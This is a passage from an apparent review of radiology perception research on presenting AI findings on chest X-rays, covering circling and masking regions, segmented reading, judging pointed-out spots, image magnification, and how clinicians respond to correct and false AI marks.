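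Cropping the image to the region would have hidden all of these tumours, but residents still found 18% of them in a fifth of a second with the circle present.

### Distraction or doubt about the border

Krupinski and colleagues think that the surrounding image distracts readers. On their account, nearby vessels and ribs draw attention away from the region, and readers mistake their features for those of a tumour. The circle helps readers ignore these structures, and masking removes them.

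A more mundane possibility is that residents without a circle misjudged the region's border. The advance cue marked only the top and bottom of the region and vanished before the X-ray appeared, so they had to remember where the border ran and might have wrongly counted a suspicious shadow near the edge as inside. *Spatial uncertainty explains exogenous and endogenous attentional cuing effects* distinguishes between a cue making a target easier to see and a cue improving the observer's decision by reducing uncertainty about where the target is. A circle would remove most doubt about the border, and heavy masking would remove some of it by hiding many of the shadows that a resident could misplace.

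Both explanations fit the masking results. Distraction fits the fifth experiment better, because doubt about the border does not obviously explain why a circle would make tumours outside it harder to detect. I expect both contributed, but we can't tell from the experiments how much each did.

 Either way, an AI mark on the full image would settle where the border is.

*Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds* (Kundel, Nodine and Toto, 1999) provides separate evidence of distraction. Four radiologists read 24 radiographs, half of which contained a prominent abnormality unrelated to nodules. The abnormalities did not change how the radiologists searched, but they made it harder to recognise a faint simulated nodule elsewhere on the film. Masking the abnormalities might make the nodule easier to recognise, but the clinician needs to know about them too.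 The evidence on distraction is also mixed, since experiments in which readers saw films one section at a time gave the opposite result.

Cropping an X-ray cannot remove the anatomy that lies directly over a nodule. In *Subtle lung nodules*, 15 experienced radiologists looked for simulated nodules 3.2 to 6.4 mm across in 8 cm by 8 cm squares of lung. The researchers moved each nodule within 6 mm of the centre so that different ribs and vessels overlapped it. These shifts changed the AUC by 14% on average and by as much as 28%.

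### Later attempts with gaze feedback

Krupinski expected the benefits of circling to extend to other kinds of radiological search. Later studies of gaze feedback found much smaller effects, mostly in beginners, although they did not reproduce the original circle exactly.

Donovan, Manning and Crawford, in *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, tested 40 people, from complete novices to experienced readers of chest X-rays. The films contained 28 nodules, 24 of them real. Half of the participants saw a record of their own gaze before judging each film again, and the other half only had a second look. Feedback improved the score by 3.3% on average. First-year radiography students gained 8.4% with feedback, while comparable students who only had a second look gained 5.3%, which was not significant. The experienced readers did not benefit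 from feedback.

The display was different from the one in 1990. It showed the whole path of the eyes, with a translucent circle at every fixation longer than 300 milliseconds, and it disappeared before participants gave their second rating. In Krupinski's experiments, a single circle stayed on the image while the resident judged it. The weak result is therefore stronger evidence against gaze feedback than against outlining one region.

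Experienced readers can even get worse after feedback. *The effect of feedback on performance in a fracture detection task*, by Donovan, Manning and colleagues, tested how well readers found wrist fractures. The later paper reports that experts and second-year students performed worse after feedback.

A display of someone else's gaze may be a closer parallel to an AI mark, because both come from outside the reader. In *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules*, Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) showed radiographers a 20-second recording of another person's gaze while searching the same film. Novices consistently found nodules more accurately after watching a nodule search. Experienced radiographers improved in one experiment but not in the next. In the first experiment, recordings from an expert radiologist and a novice were equally helpful,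 perhaps because both had spent similar amounts of time looking at the nodules. The benefit disappeared when the researchers substituted eye movements recorded on unrelated pictures and told participants that they came from an expert, so the guidance had to point to relevant places to help.

*Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) reports that showing people where they have already searched does not seem to help. Gaze displays did not help students learn either. In *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* (Kok, Niehorster and colleagues, 2024), 26 students practised with highlights on the areas where they had looked for at least a second. On a later test without highlights, they got 60% of cases right, compared with 69% for students who had practised without them, but the analysis left it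 unclear whether the groups really differed. Only four of the 26 reported using the highlights to reconsider a decision. Because the study tested learning, it does not show whether a highlight helps while it is on the screen.

### From simulated tumours to AI marks

The surround was unlikely to help much in the 1993 experiments because the tumours were simulated. Researchers added a smooth, round shadow to a normal film, and such a shadow cannot pull on nearby vessels, blur the edge of the heart or come with enlarged lymph nodes. The surround could still help a resident recognise normal anatomy, but it contained no evidence of disease.

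The 200-millisecond view had a similar effect, because it was too short for readers to follow a vessel's branches or compare the two lungs. In the second experiment, the circle still helped at two seconds, but the researchers did not repeat the masking at that duration. The drop in false alarms from 43% to 29% was therefore shown only for brief views, and masking might do less good, or some harm, when readers have time to use the surrounding image.

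Half of the circles contained a tumour, which also made them much more reliable than many AI marks. In the British test of nodule software, only about 6% of flagged patients had a cancer that the software had found. The residents accepted 30% of the tumour-free regions when these were circled on the full image. If clinicians accepted false marks at the same rate, the 943 false flags would produce about 283 false alarms. The real figure could be higher, because software tends to put its false marks on structures that look like nodules, whereas the researchers chose tumour-free regions to match the tumours' positions. It could also be lower, because clinicians who know that most marks are wrong may demand stronger evidence.

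Finally, the residents had no reason to treat a circle as a sign of disease. An AI mark means the software has found something, and a clinician may give that some weight before looking. The experiments therefore measured how an outline affects perception, without the influence of an AI's opinion.

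## Reading in sections and judging a spot without searching

Krupinski and colleagues found that masking most of the chest reduced false alarms. Thirteen years earlier, two members of that team, Nodine and Kundel, had found that false alarms increased when radiologists read chest films one piece at a time. Around the time of that earlier study, a group at Harvard found that radiologists were worse at telling disease from normal anatomy when someone else chose the spot than when they searched the film themselves. The piece-by-piece experiment is relevant to what a crop removes, and the Harvard work is relevant to accepting or rejecting a flag.

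### Six sections instead of a whole film

In *Global and segmented search for lung nodules of different edge gradients* (1980), Carmody, Nodine and Kundel asked staff and resident radiologists to look for nodules, sometimes on the complete film and sometimes on six sections of it shown separately.

Having radiologists go through a film as six small sections was supposed to help them cover more of it and overlook fewer nodules. Radiologists never look directly at large parts of the lungs, and in earlier laboratory work people had found more geometric shapes when the display was smaller.

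The radiologists found no more nodules when they read the films in sections than when they read them whole, but they reported 37% more false positives. They were worse at telling nodules from normal anatomy when reading in sections, rather than just more willing to report a finding.

Six equal sections of a standard 35 by 43 cm film would each measure about 14 by 18 cm, which is larger than most crops a designer would consider. However, the cuts fell at fixed places, so a shadow near a cut could be separated from the rest of the vessel it belonged to. A crop centred on the shadow would keep some anatomy on every side.

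### Comparing a spot with the rest of the chest

The researchers' explanation is that radiologists recognise a nodule partly by comparing the suspicious spot with normal structures elsewhere on the same patient's film, such as other ribs and vessels. One radiologist in the 1980 study, who tended to go back and forth between two sections before deciding about an ambiguous area, had similar false positive rates with sections and whole films. This is what we would expect if the explanation were right, although a single reader is weak evidence.

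In *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (1981), Carmody, Nodine and Kundel looked for these comparisons in eye movements. Four radiologists went through a set of ten chest images six times, searching each image for up to 10 seconds. Six of the images contained a nodule. The researchers counted a comparison whenever a radiologist looked at the nodule, moved at least 5 degrees away and then came back to it.

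| Decision about a nodule the radiologist had looked at | Nodules with a comparison |
|---|---|
| Reported with high confidence | 19% |
| Reported with moderate confidence | 55% |
| Reported with low confidence | 83% |
| Not reported | 86% |

Radiologists evidently looked back and forth more when they were unsure, but it is less clear that this helped them. They compared most of the nodules they did not report, so comparison may lead a reader to dismiss real nodules as well as false ones. The procedure also exaggerated the pattern. Radiologists ended the trial by pressing a key when they found a nodule, so they had little time for a second look at an obvious one, while an unreported nodule stayed on the screen for the full 10 seconds.

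Another experiment in the same paper prevented comparison by showing each chest image for only 60 to 480 milliseconds, after a cross had marked where to look. Three readers made 6,912 judgements. Detection of nodules stopped improving after 180 milliseconds, at about 84%. At the longest exposure, the readers detected every nodule in the most visible group but only 53% of those in the least visible. Carmody and colleagues concluded that readers had to look at normal structures elsewhere to settle the difficult cases, because the area around the nodule did not contain the information they needed.

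The data don't fully support that conclusion, because a very faint nodule might stay ambiguous no matter how long someone looked or where else they looked. Krupinski and colleagues found little improvement when residents had two seconds, long enough for a few glances around the chest. The 1981 images also all came from one man's chest and one woman's, so after many repetitions the readers may have been comparing each image with their memory of the normal one.

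If the explanation is right, a tight crop removes everything a reader would use for comparison, while a context view keeps whatever normal structures happen to lie nearby. In the eye-movement experiment, 5 degrees was about 5.5 cm on a full-size film, so a crop centred on the nodule would have to be at least 11 cm wide to leave room for an eye movement of that length to either side. These figures give an idea of how far the radiologists' eyes were travelling, but 11 cm is not a minimum width for a safe crop, because the researchers chose the 5-degree threshold themselves and shorter comparisons may be useful.

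The example of the radiologist who alternated between sections suggests a simpler remedy than a wider crop. A reader may not need to see the whole chest at once, provided they can quickly switch to the rest of it.

### Asking radiologists about a named feature

The Harvard experiments changed the task but kept the whole film in view. *A two-stage detection model applied to skilled visual search by radiologists* (Swensson, 1980) reports two sets of results that Swensson obtained with Samuel Hessel and Peter Herman. The three published the first set in full in 1982.

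It used 27 chest films. The researchers picked out 47 subtle abnormalities that would affect a patient's health or treatment, and 82 features that looked like disease but were artefacts, normal variants or overlapping normal structures. Eight radiologists read the films under three conditions:

- In free search, they reported every abnormality they could find.
- In focused search, they did the same within marked areas of the film, which between them included all 129 features.
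- In the non-search task, the researchers gave the exact location of each feature and named the abnormality it might be, and the radiologist rated how likely it was to be real.

All eight radiologists separated the abnormalities from the lookalikes better when they searched than in the non-search task, as measured by their ROC curves, even though nobody can overlook a feature that someone has pointed out. Free and focused search gave similar results, so narrowing the area did no harm as long as the radiologists still had to find the abnormalities themselves.

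The other experiment used only nodules, and its design matches the follow-up that the group published in 1985. Six radiologists read 48 films, each with and without a simulated nodule. The researchers listed 222 places on these films where normal structures resembled a nodule. In free search, the radiologists reported anything abnormal, and the researchers added 48 films with other diseases to disguise their interest in nodules. In the nodule search, the radiologists reported only nodules, including doubtful ones. In the final, non-search task, they rated each listed place.

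Every radiologist again did better with search than without it, even though they had already read the films several times before the non-search task. Free search also produced better results than searching for nodules alone. The approximate rates below come from the points that Swensson used to represent the group's performance.

| | Nodules reported | Lookalikes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | 54% | 3% |
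| Search for nodules only | 64% | 12% |

On one pass through 48 nodules and 222 lookalikes, a radiologist would report about 26 nodules and 6 lookalikes in free search. When searching for nodules alone, the radiologist would report about 31 nodules and 26 lookalikes, which is five more nodules and twenty more false alarms. The instruction to include doubtful nodules must explain part of this increase, but the radiologists' ROC curves were also worse when they searched for nodules alone.

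### Noticing a feature and evaluating it

Swensson explained the results by dividing detection into two stages. While a radiologist searches, automatic visual processes pick out certain features. The radiologist then considers each of these features and decides whether to report it.

In the model, every feature has two scores. *X* is how strongly it stands out during search, and *Y* is how much it resembles disease when the radiologist considers it. During search, the radiologist reports a feature only if

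*X* > *C* and *Y* > *R*

where *C* is the cut-off for noticing it and *R* is the cut-off for reporting it. In the non-search task the researcher has already selected the feature, so only *Y* > *R* matters.

Both scores follow normal distributions, scaled so that the lookalikes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the mixed abnormalities, the model fitted the results when the real abnormalities had an average *X* of 2.0, with the same spread, and *C* was 1.25. The share of features that a searching radiologist would notice follows from the normal distribution:

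- Lookalikes: P(*X* > 1.25) = 10.6%, or about 9 of 82
- Abnormalities: P(*X* > 1.25) = 77.3%, or about 36 of 47

A radiologist who searches the image therefore never has to consider about 73 of the 82 lookalikes. In the non-search task, the radiologist has to judge all 82 using only the second stage. Search can be more accurate only if the first stage is better than the second at telling lookalikes from real abnormalities. This led Swensson to suggest that much of a radiologist's skill lies in automatic selection, and that radiologists can't apply this skill to a spot someone has already pointed out.

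The model is a possible explanation with little independent support. Other combinations of values fitted the mixed abnormalities almost equally well, and the model could not closely match the shape of the nodule results. Carmody's work suggests a simpler explanation, that someone searching a film sees many normal structures before reaching a suspicious one, while someone rating a particular place may look only there. The radiologists in the non-search task could have compared the spot with the rest of the chest, but without eye tracking nobody knows whether they did.

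### From a named feature to an AI flag

A clinician who accepts or rejects an AI flag is doing something close to the non-search task, because the software has already chosen the location and often named the abnormality. Swensson thought radiologists were at a disadvantage in the same situation in ordinary practice, when a colleague asks about a particular feature at a conference or in an informal consultation.

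The resemblance is in the task more than in what the reader sees. The non-search radiologists had the complete film, so their results are as much evidence against asking for a quick judgment of a finding marked on the full image as against asking for one of a crop. A tight crop would also remove the surrounding area, adding to whatever disadvantage comes from not searching.

An AI flag is also evidence of disease, because software flags diseased areas more often than healthy ones. The Harvard researchers, by contrast, named a suspected abnormality whether the area showed real disease or only resembled it, so the suggestion could not help a radiologist tell the two apart.

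How much weight a flag deserves depends on how accurate the software is and how common the abnormality is among the patients. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* used boxes set to 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 120 films with a nodule or mass and 60 without. At those rates, 96 abnormal films and 12 normal ones would have a box, so 89% of the boxed films would be abnormal. If only 20 of 1,000 films had a nodule, the same software would box 16 of them and 196 normal films, so less than 8% of the boxed films would be abnormal.

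Recent software varies widely in how often it flags something falsely. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), 47% to 66% of the flags from two AI models were wrong, depending on the model and the collection of X-rays. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) tested three programs on people attending health screening. The programs made 65 to 147 false detections per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the human first readers. A clinician working with such software would spend much more time on false candidates than one reading alone.

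In *Computer-aided Detection of Small Pulmonary Nodules in Chest Radiographs*, De Boo, Uffmann and colleagues (2011) tested three residents and three experienced radiologists on the films of 113 patients, with CT as the reference standard. The readers first assessed each film unaided. They could then display the software's marks as up to five translucent circles on the full image, and switch them on and off. The software marked 47 of the 101 nodules and made 194 false marks, so only about one mark in five was correct.

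Together, the six readers rejected 94 of 282 correct marks (33%). They rejected 68% of the correct marks on nodules that were hard to see, compared with 12% of those on more visible nodules. They found only about 23 more nodules in total with the software than without it. If they had accepted every correct mark and no false ones, their average sensitivity would have reached 70%. Their actual sensitivity with the software was 45% for the residents and 51% for the experienced radiologists.

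One would expect this if people are poor judges of spots that their own search passed over, but it does not test that idea. De Boo and colleagues had no condition in which readers searched for the same nodules with equal knowledge of where they might be, and a faint nodule is hard to confirm however the reader comes to notice it. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, a 2012 study, six readers dismissed a smaller share of correct marks, 32 of 192 (17%), and most of those were again on nodules that were hard to see. They dismissed the same number in the second half of the study as in the first, so practice did not make them more likely to accept a correct mark.

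False marks misled De Boo's six readers less often than the circling experiments would suggest. Krupinski's residents accepted 30% of the tumour-free spots when a circle surrounded them on the full image. In De Boo's study, false marks probably led to 61 new false positives in 1,164 opportunities, or about 5%. That figure excludes false marks on spots a reader would have reported anyway, but the gap is still large. It probably arose because De Boo's readers had already searched the film, had no time limit and were using software that was usually wrong. Their caution would also have made them more reluctant to accept correct marks.

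### Why removing the surround helped in one experiment and hurt in another

Masking cut false alarms by about a third, while sections raised them by about a third. The designs differed in several ways at once.

| | Masking around a spot | Film in six sections | Judging a named feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge one place | Search | Judge one place |
| Target | Simulated tumour | Nodule | Any abnormality, or nodules only |
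| Viewing | A fifth of a second | Long enough to search | Long enough to look around |
| Anatomy in view | Region and a quarter of the surround | One section at a time | Whole film |
| Normal places | Matched to the tumours' positions | Any place a reader reported | Chosen because they resembled disease |
| Result | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms | Worse discrimination than with search |

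The amount of anatomy in view is unlikely to explain the conflict, since the heaviest mask probably left a little over a quarter of the image visible and each section showed a sixth of the film. The type of target can't explain it either, because readers in both experiments knew they were looking for a nodule or a small tumour. In the Harvard nodule experiment, where the surrounding context never changed, it mattered whether readers looked for one disease or for any abnormality.

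Viewing time may better explain why the results differ. The residents had too little time to use the surrounding image, whereas the radiologists who read in sections had time to make comparisons, but much of the film was missing. If so, both results are correct, and the result from reading in sections applies better to a clinician who can spend several seconds on a flag.

The difference between searching and judging probably contributed too. The residents in the masking experiment already knew which place to rate. The radiologists who searched each section had to choose their own candidates, and every section gave them new normal structures to mistake for a nodule. A tight crop of an AI finding is closer to the masking experiment because it presents only one candidate, so it should not cause this problem.

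Krupinski's tumour-free spots, on the other hand, did not have to look suspicious, so readers needed the surrounding image less to reject them than clinicians do to reject the vessels and rib edges that AI software tends to mark. An experiment on cropping that used randomly chosen normal spots would therefore tend to underestimate how many false alarms cropping causes in practice.

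## Enlarging and shrinking the image

A tight crop removes the surrounding context and enlarges the region that remains. Krupinski's masks hid the context but kept the region the same size on the screen. The paediatrician P12 was worried about enlargement, warning that small things can look big after zooming. Researchers can isolate the effect of size by enlarging or shrinking an image without cropping it. Most such studies used whole images, and none appears to have used crops selected by AI.

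### Visual angle

How large something looks depends on its width and on the viewer's distance from it. Visual angle combines the two. For an object of width *w* at distance *d*, it is

2 × arctan(*w* / 2*d*)

A 10 mm nodule shown at life size spans a visual angle of 0.8 degrees from 70 cm away. Enlarged four times, it is 40 mm wide on the screen and spans 3.3 degrees. A viewer would get the same angle by leaning in to 17.5 cm from the life-size image.

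Enlarging a detail does not always make it easier to see. Vision researchers test this with striped patterns, counting how many pairs of light and dark stripes, called cycles, fit into one degree of visual angle. Fisher and Brauer (1989), in *Impact of Image Size on Effectiveness of Digital Imaging Systems*, put the best range for human vision at 3 to 6 cycles per degree. Much broader or finer stripes need more contrast to be visible.

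A nodule on a chest X-ray can be thought of, roughly, as a single pale stripe 10 mm wide, and a fracture as a single dark stripe 0.5 mm wide. Each stripe is half a cycle.

| Feature | Life size, from 70 cm | Four times life size |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule, 10 mm | 0.6 cycles per degree | 0.15 cycles per degree |
| Fracture line, 0.5 mm | 12 cycles per degree | 3 cycles per degree |

Enlarging the image brings the fracture into the best range but moves the nodule further from it. A nodule with a crisp border would lose less visibility, because the border is fine detail. When a faint, soft-edged nodule fills the screen, its brightness changes so gradually that the reader may not notice where it begins. Fisher and Brauer similarly write that small details need magnifying, but that viewers see soft-tissue features best from farther away.

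### Zooming past the recorded detail

If the detector records one pixel every 0.175 mm, the 10 mm nodule is 57 pixels wide. To fill a window 600 pixels wide, the software must enlarge it about 10.5 times in each direction, which gives roughly 110 screen pixels for every one the detector measured. The software estimates the extra pixels from their neighbours, a process called interpolation. If two adjacent pixels have brightness values of 100 and 121, simple linear interpolation puts 102, 104, 106 and so on between them. Interpolation cannot show detail that the detector did not record, such as a very fine crack in a bone.

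The American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Technical Standard for Electronic Practice of Medical Imaging* also states that the equipment that took the image, not the screen, sets the limit on fine detail. The finest pattern that pixels can represent has one cycle for every two pixels, or about 2.9 cycles per millimetre at a pixel spacing of 0.175 mm.

Zooming can still help. According to the standard, a viewer at arm's length is most sensitive to patterns of about 0.5 cycles per millimetre on the screen, so zooming can often reveal subtle detail that is too fine to see at true size. By these figures, a magnification of about six would bring the finest recorded detail to that level, and coarser detail would need less.

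The 600-pixel window goes well past that. On a screen with the recommended pixel spacing of about 0.2 mm, the nodule would be 12 cm wide, or 12 times life size. From 70 cm away it would span nearly 10 degrees, as wide as the useful field of view given in Van De Luecht and Reed's review. A reader looking at the middle of the nodule would see its edges at the limit of useful vision, and would have to move their eyes around it to see its outline.

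The interpolation method matters too. The usual methods blur edges slightly, but some newer ones sharpen them. *Assessing the diagnostic performance of MediXpar texture analysis*, a dental imaging study, warns that edge-sharpening methods can create apparent fine structure that could be mistaken for real anatomy. The study examined software measurements of texture, so it does not show that clinicians make this mistake. But zooming with such a method could add detail that is not in the patient, and a designer can avoid this by choosing one that does not sharpen edges. The College's standard also says that a display should indicate when someone has cropped the image.

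Unlike digital zoom, magnification mammography records extra information. A radiographer takes a second X-ray with the breast further from the detector, which spreads its shadow over more pixels. *Digital zoom of the full-field digital mammogram versus magnification mammography* (Øynes, Strøm and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies in which radiologists used one method or the other to judge specks of calcium. Sensitivity was 85% with zoom and 93% with magnification, while specificity was 56% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In experiments with test objects, magnification did better with specks smaller than 0.2 mm, for which the extra information would matter most.

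So zoom did not produce noticeably more false alarms than true magnification, but both could still produce more than an ordinary view. Øynes and colleagues cite earlier work in which additional imaging of suspected calcium specks, commonly done with magnification, lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. This is the opposite of what P12 feared, although extra X-rays also give the radiologist new information, which a digital crop cannot.

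### Chest X-rays at life size and below

Experiments on chest X-rays mostly compare images close to life size with smaller ones. Schaefer, Prokop and colleagues (1992), in *Impact of hard-copy size on observer performance in digital chest radiography*, printed chest images of ten healthy volunteers at full length and at two-thirds, half and five-elevenths of that length. The images included simulated nodules, fine lines and clusters of tiny spots. Eight radiologists made 18,000 judgements.

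Shrinking the prints made lines and tiny spots harder to detect but made no major difference for nodules. Readers detected lines less well once the print was half length or shorter. They detected tiny spots as well as on conventional film only when the digital prints were close to full size. This pattern fits the calculation above, in which shrinking has little effect on nodules. The researchers used ROC analysis, so a greater willingness to report lines on larger prints can't explain the result.

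The results were less clear for real disease. *Digital chest imaging using a selenium detector* (Van Heesewijk et al., 1997) compared life-size prints with prints at 56% of life size in 65 patients, using CT as the reference standard. The AUC for shadows in the lung was 0.78 at both sizes. For interstitial disease, which often shows as fine lines, it was 0.74 at life size and 0.75 on the smaller prints. The largest difference, for abnormalities of the lung's lining (0.72 at life size and 0.67 on the smaller prints), was not significant. Perhaps real interstitial disease covers enough of the lung that readers don't depend on any one line, but the study had only three readers and could also have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

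Fisher and Brauer argue for large images even for nodules. Five radiologists looked for lesions 3 to 10 mm across in images of an artificial chest, and they found more of them on larger films at the same false-positive rate. The correlation between film size and detection was 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers plotted only three film sizes. Digital images on a video screen did as well as the largest film, though they were about half its size. Fisher and Brauer attribute this to the screen's better contrast. If so, size was not the deciding factor in that comparison.

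The Japanese study *Usefulness of Reduced Image Display Size in Softcopy Reading* (Bessho, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2009) used a monitor instead of prints. Seven observers read 30 images with a nodule and 20 without, once at 30 cm square and once at 15 cm square. The nodules were 10 to 26 mm across in the patient.

| | 30 cm | 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, ignoring location | 0.782 | 0.742 |
| AUC, requiring the right location | 0.665 | 0.669 |
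| Nodules correctly located, of 210 | 124 | 116 |
| Nodules reported in the wrong place | 24 | 17 |
| Average time for the set | 1,720 seconds | 1,201 seconds |

Observers did slightly better with the larger display, but this advantage disappeared when the scoring took location into account. Some of the apparent advantage came from observers who correctly called a film abnormal but pointed to the wrong spot. Observers took about 34 seconds per image with the larger display, compared with 24 with the smaller one. Bessho and colleagues suggest that changing the image size for a second look could improve specificity.

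Observers misplaced 24 nodules on the large images and 17 on the smaller ones, a small difference that is weak evidence that larger images cause false alarms. Four observers misplaced more nodules on the large images, one misplaced fewer, and two did equally well on both, which could easily happen by chance. These errors also all occurred on films that contained a nodule, so they do not show how often observers called a normal film abnormal.

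### Enlarging without adding detail

When someone shrinks an image for a monitor, it usually loses pixels as well as width, so a fall in accuracy could come from either. Toomey, Ryan and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Retinal Image Size and Spatial Resolution on Chest Nodule Detection*, separated the two. Eighteen experienced radiologists looked for nodules in 30 chest images from about 70 cm away, and each radiologist saw the images in two or three of these versions:

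- Full size, with 1,500 by 1,500 pixels, spanning 25 degrees (about 31 cm)
- Minimised, with 300 by 300 pixels, spanning 5 degrees (about 6 cm)
- Interpolated, with the same 300 by 300 pixels stretched to the full 25 degrees

The minimised and interpolated versions contained the same information, so any difference in reading performance must come from the enlargement. The AUC was 0.658 for the minimised images and 0.748 for the interpolated ones. This difference was significant only when the researchers treated the cases as fixed, so it should hold for other radiologists reading these 30 images but might not hold for a different set of X-rays.

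A follow-up report, *Spatial resolution and chest nodule detection* (Toomey, McEntee and colleagues, 2010), compared the full-size and interpolated versions using 12 of the American Board of Radiology's examiners. It found no significant difference, even though the interpolated images had one twenty-fifth as many original pixels. The nodules were simulated, and the researchers concluded that coarse detail was enough to find nodules of that type, so restoring the missing pixels would be a weak reason to crop tightly around them. Enlargement itself may have helped, but the images were enlarged only from thumbnail size to slightly smaller than a real chest.

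In practice, radiologists choose when to zoom. *1K versus 2K monitor* (Graf, Simon and colleagues, 2000) tested the effect of magnification and contrast adjustment on the radiographs of 48 patients, with CT as the reference standard. On the lower-resolution monitor, radiologists detected nodules better with these tools than when they saw only an overview, though they took longer. On the higher-resolution monitor, the tools made no significant difference. This suggests that zooming helped mainly by showing detail that the lower-resolution monitor could not display all at once, although contrast adjustment may account for part of the gain. The radiologists could also see the whole radiograph and choose which parts to enlarge, which a clinician given only an AI crop cannot do.

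### Enlarged scans of the brain and abdomen

The most direct count of false alarms at different image sizes comes from a study of head CT scans. In *Image size influences visual search and perception of hemorrhages when reading cranial CT*, Venjakob, Marnitz and colleagues (2016) asked 21 radiologists to look for small bleeds. Each radiologist read ten scans displayed 14 cm wide and ten others displayed 28 cm wide. The larger images were interpolated, so they contained no extra detail, and a chin rest stopped the radiologists from leaning in.

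| Average per radiologist | 14 cm | 28 cm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3.57 | 2.10 |
| Bleeds missed, of 9 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Doubling the image width cut false alarms by about 40%. Missed bleeds did not increase significantly, and a combined score that took location into account was almost the same at both sizes. The researchers think the radiologists became more cautious with large images, rather than better at recognising bleeds. Eye tracking gives this some support. Of the 20 bleeds radiologists missed on large images, they had looked at 12 for more than a second and presumably dismissed them. On small images, they had looked that long at only one of the 12 bleeds they missed.

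Ten radiologists preferred the large images, and seven of them said they could see more detail, although the large images contained no more detail than the small ones. The radiologists' ratings of each size also did not predict how well they performed with it. This is a reason to be cautious about Dayanandan and Lall's interviews, in which clinicians chose a view by how clearly it seemed to show the finding.

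The result may not carry over to nodules. The bleeds were fairly bright against the surrounding brain, and they appeared and disappeared as the radiologists scrolled through the slices. A nodule on a chest X-ray is often fainter, and the image is still. Venjakob and colleagues cite an experiment by Yamaguchi and others in which smaller images had a clear advantage for faint, hazy nodules on chest CT.

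Enlargement may also affect some readers more than others. In *The effect of image display size on observer performance*, by Gur, Klym and colleagues (2006), eight observers looked for masses in 166 abdominal CT scans at two sizes, one twice the size of the other. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sizes, but the observers differed more from one another with the enlarged images, and one did better with them.

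The strongest evidence that enlargement can do harm comes from an artificial test pattern. In *Investigation of optimal display size for viewing T1-weighted MR images*, Fujita, Kuwahata and colleagues (2016) generated a grey square containing 100 round spots of different sizes and contrasts, with brightness and noise set to resemble a brain MRI. Ten radiation therapists reported the smallest spots they could see at each contrast level when the square was displayed 10, 16 or 30 cm wide. The score is the sum of contrast times diameter for those spots, so a lower score is better.

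The average score was 306 at the reduced size, 310 at the original 16 cm and 345 at the enlarged size. Eight of the ten therapists did worse with the enlarged pattern than with the original, and the difference was statistically significant. Reducing the pattern made no significant difference.

This result supports the idea that enlarging a faint round shadow makes it harder to see, but it applies only partly to chest X-rays. The background had no ribs or vessels to obscure a spot, and the therapists knew that every spot was there, so they could not raise a false alarm. Visual angle does not fully explain the result. If it did, the smallest spots should have lost less visibility than the others, or even gained some, but the loss did not depend on spot size. The noise may have been partly responsible, because enlarging the square also turned its fine grain into visible blotches.

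### Whether magnification causes false alarms

These experiments provide little support for the claim that over-magnified regions cause false alarms. Bessho's count of misplaced nodules is consistent with the claim but could be due to chance. The only direct comparison of false alarms at two sizes with the same information comes from the brain scans, and it suggests the opposite. Toomey's enlarged images either improved discrimination or made no difference.

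The experiments also used much less magnification than the level that raises concern. Venjakob, Gur and Fujita enlarged their images about twofold. Toomey enlarged a thumbnail fivefold, but the result was still smaller than life size. A 10 mm nodule that fills a 600-pixel window is shown at 12 times life size, and nobody appears to have tested whether clinicians judge such an image correctly. The claim could be true at that scale, even though the experiments at lower magnification don't support it.

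The concern is more plausible for fractures, which were P12's example. Enlargement should make any thin line easier to see, including a skin fold that crosses a rib. In Schaefer's study, radiologists detected lines better on larger prints, but the researchers had added those lines to healthy chests, and no print was larger than life size. Telling a fracture from a skin fold would still depend on how much of the surrounding image the crop includes.

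For a faint nodule, the more likely error is to dismiss it. De Boo's readers rejected most of the correct marks on nodules that were hard to see. Fujita's results suggest that enlarging a faint nodule to fill the whole window might make it even less convincing. To avoid this, a designer could open the crop at a moderate size and let the clinician shrink it as well as enlarge it.

Magnification can also hide a change in size. AuntMinnie's *Magnification matters for lesion tracking* describes an MRI experiment in which all three reviewers could tell two simulated lesions apart by size when one was at least 15% wider than the other. A nodule that grows from 10 to 12 mm becomes 20% wider, which exceeds that margin. But if the software enlarges each crop until the nodule fills the window, the nodule will look the same size in the old and new images, and a clinician comparing them would see no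 growth. Using the same magnification for both images would keep the difference visible.

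## An AI verdict with and without a box on the full image

The circles in Krupinski's experiments marked a place without suggesting that it was diseased. AI software also gives an opinion, which a designer could show alone, as a word or a score beside the X-ray. Several experiments gave clinicians AI advice both with and without a mark on the image, to find out what the location adds. All of them used the full radiograph, so they provide no evidence about crops.

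### Sham verdicts on 90 radiographs

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 frontal chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had a single biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the other half had no nodule or mass on CT. For each X-ray, the radiologist decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT.

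There was no AI. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen every verdict, but the radiologists in the study believed they were evaluating several AI programs. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The verdicts were correct for 78 films and wrong for 12: eight healthy patients labelled abnormal and four cancers labelled normal. That gives a sensitivity of 41/45 (91%) and a specificity of 37/45 (82%). For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUC is the average of the two, here 0.87, so the researchers could truthfully tell the radiologists that it was above 0.85.

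The four conditions were:

- No AI, which always came first.
- A verdict alone, which the radiologists believed would stay in the patient's record.
- A verdict alone, which they believed the researchers would delete.
- A verdict that would stay in the record, with a box around the suspicious region whenever it was "Abnormal". This condition always came last.

The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story, leaving five. All six are also authors of the paper, but they learned of the deception only after the last session.

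| | No AI | Verdict, kept | Verdict, deleted | Verdict and box, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed after a wrong "Normal" (4 films) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
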